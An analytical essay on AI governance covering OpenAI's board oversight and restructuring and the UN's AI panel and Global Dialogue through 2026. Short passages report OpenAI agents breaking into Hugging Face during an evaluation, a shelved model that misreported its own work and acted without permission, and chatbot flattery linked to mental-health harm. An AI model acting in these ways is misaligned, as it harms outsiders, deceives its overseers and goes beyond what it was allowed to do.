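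Altman pointed to OpenAI's Model Spec, published that month, as a first step. It is a public description of how the company's models should behave, and critics can use it to tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or a decision they can dispute. He gave the example of a questionable request that a model should refuse to answer but should translate into French if asked.

Collecting opinions would be easier than reconciling them. If half the world wants a chatbot to criticise religion freely and the other half wants it to refuse, no average satisfies both, so somebody has to decide what users may choose for themselves. Governments also cast the votes at the UN, and they do not always want what their citizens want. Altman did not say that the result would bind OpenAI, and the UN gave its later AI bodies other tasks.

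### Who oversees OpenAI?

In 2016, Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were an outsider, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. Thompson read the passage aloud, and Altman said he still thought something like it would be good, but that he probably shouldn't say much more. Thompson asked him to say a little more, but Altman declined.

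He also said little about two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They had voted to dismiss him in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and both women lost their seats. Shortly before the summit they argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves because the pressure to make profits is too strong. Their own case is good evidence that formal powers can fail, since OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal right to remove the chief executive but could not keep him out. Still, one dismissal that the board explained poorly does not show that every company's board would fail, and Toner and McCauley had reason to be critical after losing the dispute.

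Toner had also said in a podcast that week that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Altman replied that he disagreed with "her recollection of events", but declined to go through it line by line. He said that OpenAI had considered ChatGPT a minor research preview, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. All of this could be true even if nobody told the directors that ChatGPT was about to launch. If Toner is right, the board had no chance to question OpenAI's most important release beforehand.

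Altman said only that the voice was not Johansson's and was not supposed to be. Thompson was puzzled that OpenAI had asked her to become a sixth voice when one of its existing five sounded so much like her, but he got no explanation.

The new Safety and Security Committee that Dilg had mentioned consisted of Altman, three other directors and five of the company's technical and policy experts, according to OpenAI (2024). It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to supervise decisions he was responsible for as chief executive.

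Altman left the committee that September, as Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board had the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This was a clear improvement, but the committee's members were still OpenAI directors.

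OpenAI later planned to restructure so that its non-profit would no longer oversee the business, but it agreed to keep the non-profit in control after the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the non-profit appoints and removes the new for-profit company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, and its chair may not sit on the for-profit board.

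*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* questioned how effective the safeguards would be. One weakness is that Delaware required only two of the non-profit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the for-profit board, so the others can sit on both.

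The episode mostly supports Toner and McCauley, since OpenAI made these commitments only after public officials had pressed it. It also produced an odd substitute for the board that Altman had imagined in 2016. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. An official elected by a state of about a million people therefore negotiated on behalf of the whole world, which had no vote.

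### What later events say about learning through release

When asked in Geneva what the first big harm from AI would be, Altman named cybersecurity, though he was not sure it would come first. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Altman had identified the right danger, but the incident counts against relying on public release to learn about it, because a company's AI may already have harmed outsiders during testing.

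OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model is more mixed evidence. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

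The decision supports Altman on two points. OpenAI found the faults by testing the model's behaviour, without fully understanding how it worked, and it gave up a product launch for safety, which Leike might not have expected in 2024. But OpenAI found the faults before release. The model was also worse than its predecessor in these respects, so a good record with one model did not carry over to the next, which iterative deployment depends on. And because the model was more capable but less safe, OpenAI could evidently measure capability and safety separately, even if it could not divide its budget between them.

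By November 2026, Altman wanted limits on AI agreed in advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, first proposed them for the whole industry, with perplexity as a common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is the same as if there were eight equally likely choices. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before going past each limit.

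This is still partly iterative deployment, because the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grew. But Altman had changed his answer to Thompson's challenge. In 2024 he had treated a lack of understanding as something developers could work around, and now he treated it as a reason to hold back, at least for superintelligence. He and Brockman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be uncontrollable if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

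Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Perplexity would also be a poor guide to the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model can predict text very well and still mislead its user about what it has done. And AI companies would agree on the limits among themselves, which is the kind of self-government that Toner and McCauley had warned against.

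## How the meetings fed into the UN's work on AI

During AI Governance Day in Geneva, the UN Advisory Body held its last meeting in Singapore. Its members included executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as officials and academics. Its co-chair, Carme Artigas, reported to Geneva by video with the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Artigas listed six conclusions, and the UN acted on some of them within 15 months. However, the dates suggest that the UN mostly brought these ideas to the Geneva meetings rather than taking them from there.

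### What became of the six conclusions

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Three days later, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. They promised to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but did not settle the details until 26 August 2025, in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

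| Artigas in Geneva, May 2024 | Advisory Body's final report | Global Digital Compact | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable scientific information for policymakers | A panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks | A promise to create the panel | A 40-member panel with one annual report and optional briefs |
| Regular dialogue to link existing efforts | A dialogue twice a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents | A promise to start a dialogue | A dialogue once a year for up to two days, with no provision on incidents |
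| International cooperation on standards | An exchange with a register of definitions and standards | A call for standards bodies to work together | No exchange |
| Support for the global South | A network of centres offering training, computing power and data | Partnerships on training and skills | Encouragement to UN agencies to help within their existing resources |
| Shared money, expertise, data and computing power | A global fund and a framework for training data | A request for voluntary funding options | Voluntary donations to support the panel and dialogue, but no fund |
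| A coordinating mechanism | A small AI office under the Secretary-General | A request for a plan for a wider digital office | Support from existing UN staff |

States adopted the panel and the dialogue, which cost little and were not binding, but narrowed both. Neither may deal with military AI. The panel reviews existing research, and its reports must be "non-prescriptive". The panel lost the extra reports on new risks that the Advisory Body had wanted, but it can still publish a thematic brief whenever it thinks one necessary. The dialogue lost more, because the Advisory Body had also wanted governments to use it to tell one another about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

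The proposed fund shrank at each stage. An early draft of the Compact set a target of $100 million for the fund's launch in 2025. The final Compact only asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding. The resolution encourages donors to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel to meetings, which lets their governments take part in the discussion but does not help their researchers train models.

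The Advisory Body also recommended a small office rather than the international agency that participants at some of the Geneva tables had proposed, although its terms of reference had allowed it to plan an agency. Brookings named António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Sam Altman among those who wanted a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Advisory Body added that graver risks might one day justify a body with powers to monitor and enforce. In January 2025 the UN turned Gill's office into an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers much more than AI.

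### Did Geneva influence the UN?

Diplomats had written down most of these ideas before the Geneva meetings. The first draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, covered all six of the conclusions Artigas presented eight weeks later: a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, cooperation on standards, training for poorer countries, a fund and a coordinating office. The draft also listed the ITU's AI for Good conference, which had not yet held a governance day, among the existing efforts to build on.

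One part of the Global Digital Compact did change after the meeting. Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations, had issued a revised draft on 15 May that replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group on AI Governance" (covered in Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*). The final Compact went back to a dialogue, which Artigas had recommended in Geneva. Delegates may have picked up the idea there, but they could also have heard it from the Advisory Body, which had already briefed member states three times that year.

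The Advisory Body counted the event as a consultation. "AI for Good Global Summit, 29–31 May" is the last of 47 entries in its list for 2024. AI Governance Day fell within those dates but is not named in the entry, the seven recommendations or resolution 79/325. The entry is evidence that the Advisory Body had contact with the summit, but only weak evidence that the summit influenced its work, because the group finished its last meeting on 29 May. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington traces the UN Scientific Panel directly to the Advisory Body's recommendation.

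The UN's white paper on AI governance also predates the meeting. A working group of UN agencies, led jointly by the ITU and UNESCO, published it on 2 May. It analyses which existing UN institutions and international rules could apply to AI. The group's co-chairs, Tomas Lamanauskas of the ITU and Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, closed AI Governance Day, where the UN also presented a report on its agencies' AI projects. The event brought both documents to a wider audience but did not produce them. Resolution 79/325 later listed the working group among the bodies that should support the new panel and dialogue.

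The Geneva meetings more plausibly produced something new in technical standards. In 2024 the ITU and two other international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, announced there that they would collaborate on watermarking and deepfake detection. A watermark here is a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI-generated content, and a deepfake is a realistic but false image or recording. In July 2025 the partners published a survey of existing standards and a paper advising governments. Both are useful preparation, but neither is a standard that a company could follow. The three bodies already worked together on AI, so the collaboration added a new subject to an existing partnership.

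The Advisory Body had wanted to go further, because standards bodies had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Two recruitment systems could therefore both meet a fairness standard, even if one treated men and women alike only on average and the other treated equally qualified men and women alike. The proposed exchange would have kept a common register of such definitions. At the 2025 summit the ITU and its partners launched a database of AI standards, which makes the competing definitions easier to find but does not reconcile them.

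The ITU repeated the governance day in July 2025 under a new name, the AI Governance Dialogue. The co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France, summed up the discussion in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). The ITU published the summary as "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" and suggested that it "could provide a valuable input" to the UN's Global Dialogue. There is little sign that it did. The General Assembly adopted its resolution less than seven weeks later without mentioning the pillars, and the Global Dialogue's co-chairs did not include them in their 2026 list of areas of agreement.

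AI for Good's most visible contribution was a venue for the first Global Dialogue. In March 2025 the draft resolution still placed the Dialogue in New York that September, according to a message on a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. By August, negotiators had moved it to Geneva, "back-to-back" with the 2026 AI for Good summit, and kept only a launch event in New York. The resolution does not give a reason, but it requires the Dialogue to meet alongside existing UN conferences, and the summit already attracted ministers, researchers and companies. AI Governance Day may have helped by showing that the ITU could host a meeting on rules next to its summit on applications, although the summit's size might have been enough without it.

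The ITU also gained a role in running the Dialogue. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the draft had named the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office as part of the secretariat. Negotiators removed the names, but all three joined the secretariat, alongside the Secretary-General's office.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. Tammsaar told the ITU that the Dialogue should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. Before the meeting, the UN consulted widely for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the UN (2026).

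Sources disagree about attendance. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gave higher figures in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, with over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 member states sat at the same table. All 193 were entitled to attend, but by the co-chairs' count about 30 sent no delegation.

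The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, set out in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries must weigh its risks and need the capacity to shape it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
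- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

One of the programme's four themes, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", has no area of its own on this list. The consultations may explain why. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Nobody voted on the list, as with the ITU's lists from 2024, so it is better evidence of what governments did not object to than of what they would do.

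Safety was much more prominent in the work of the UN Scientific Panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July and presented it at the Dialogue. It warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that clear evidence may come too late for them to act. It reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. It also documented links between severe mental health problems and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm" (quoted in UN, 2026).

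The Panel did not propose any policies. Its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence, a reasonable fear for a body that answers to 193 governments. But governments that accept all its findings still have to look elsewhere for policy advice. A week after the report's release, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the Panel's independence. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel. The Panel's first full report is due in 2027, and the next Dialogue will take place in New York that May.

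### Should the UN do this work?

The UN's supporters can point to the countries that other forums leave out. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only 75 countries had joined any of them, including seven, all rich, that had joined every one. The other 118 had joined none. If 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, at least 88 of them had joined none of the seven initiatives.

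These countries have a practical interest in the rules. If a bank in one of them uses a foreign model to assess borrowers, the local regulator has little influence over how the developer trained it. Developers may also move to wherever the rules are weakest, so rules that cover only some countries protect everyone less.

The Panel's figures, however, show that the United States has about 75% of the computing capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Rules for the most powerful models therefore depend mainly on these two governments, and an agreement between them could achieve more than one among the other 191 UN members. National governments also have the courts and inspectors that the UN lacks, and a country's medical regulator knows far more about diagnostic software than a general meeting of diplomats does.

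The US government has taken this side. It let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, but a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN meeting that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted by Axios (2025). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He preferred rules for specific uses and sectors, which he said would give companies the certainty to adopt AI.

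That same month, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the US administration also fears international bodies would slow innovation and spread values it does not share. It does not want Russia or China to shape the standards that American companies must meet. This is a serious objection to global standards, but a weaker objection to the UN dialogue, because the dialogue cannot set standards.

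Purely local rules would also fail against some harms, because a criminal in one country can use AI to attack a hospital in another. The US government partly accepts this. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a State Department official saw value in coordinating on such harms. That month 34 other countries signed a US statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The government also sent an adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue. It seems to object less to international cooperation than to giving its rivals an equal say.

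Smaller groups can harden into rival blocs. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. China also supports the UN's work, and can present itself there as more cooperative than the United States.

Sceptics of both approaches can find support in the resolution. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, the Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, and both rely on existing budgets and donations. The General Assembly has so far scheduled only one more Dialogue. At a Brookings discussion two weeks after the first Dialogue, several participants were positive about it, but others found the talks abstract.

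A similar process led to obligations in climate policy. The Advisory Body cited the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as a model for its own proposal. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, received its first report in 1990 and agreed on a climate treaty in 1992. But global emissions kept rising for decades after that, so a treaty alone would not prove that the talks had worked.

The New York session will test the sceptics' view better than the first one did. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly will then review the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, when it may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The sceptics will have been too pessimistic if governments accept a specific duty, such as reporting serious AI incidents to one another, but they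 will have a strong case if governments produce only another list like the one from 2026.

Judging whether the UN or smaller groups do better will take longer, because the answer depends on what countries that belong to few or none of those groups do. If these countries adopt EU or G7 rules they did not help write, universal membership matters less than the UN's supporters think. The supporters are right if these countries instead ignore those rules and pass laws that draw on the Panel's findings. The ITU could collect some of this evidence in its next survey of member states by asking what each new AI law was based on.
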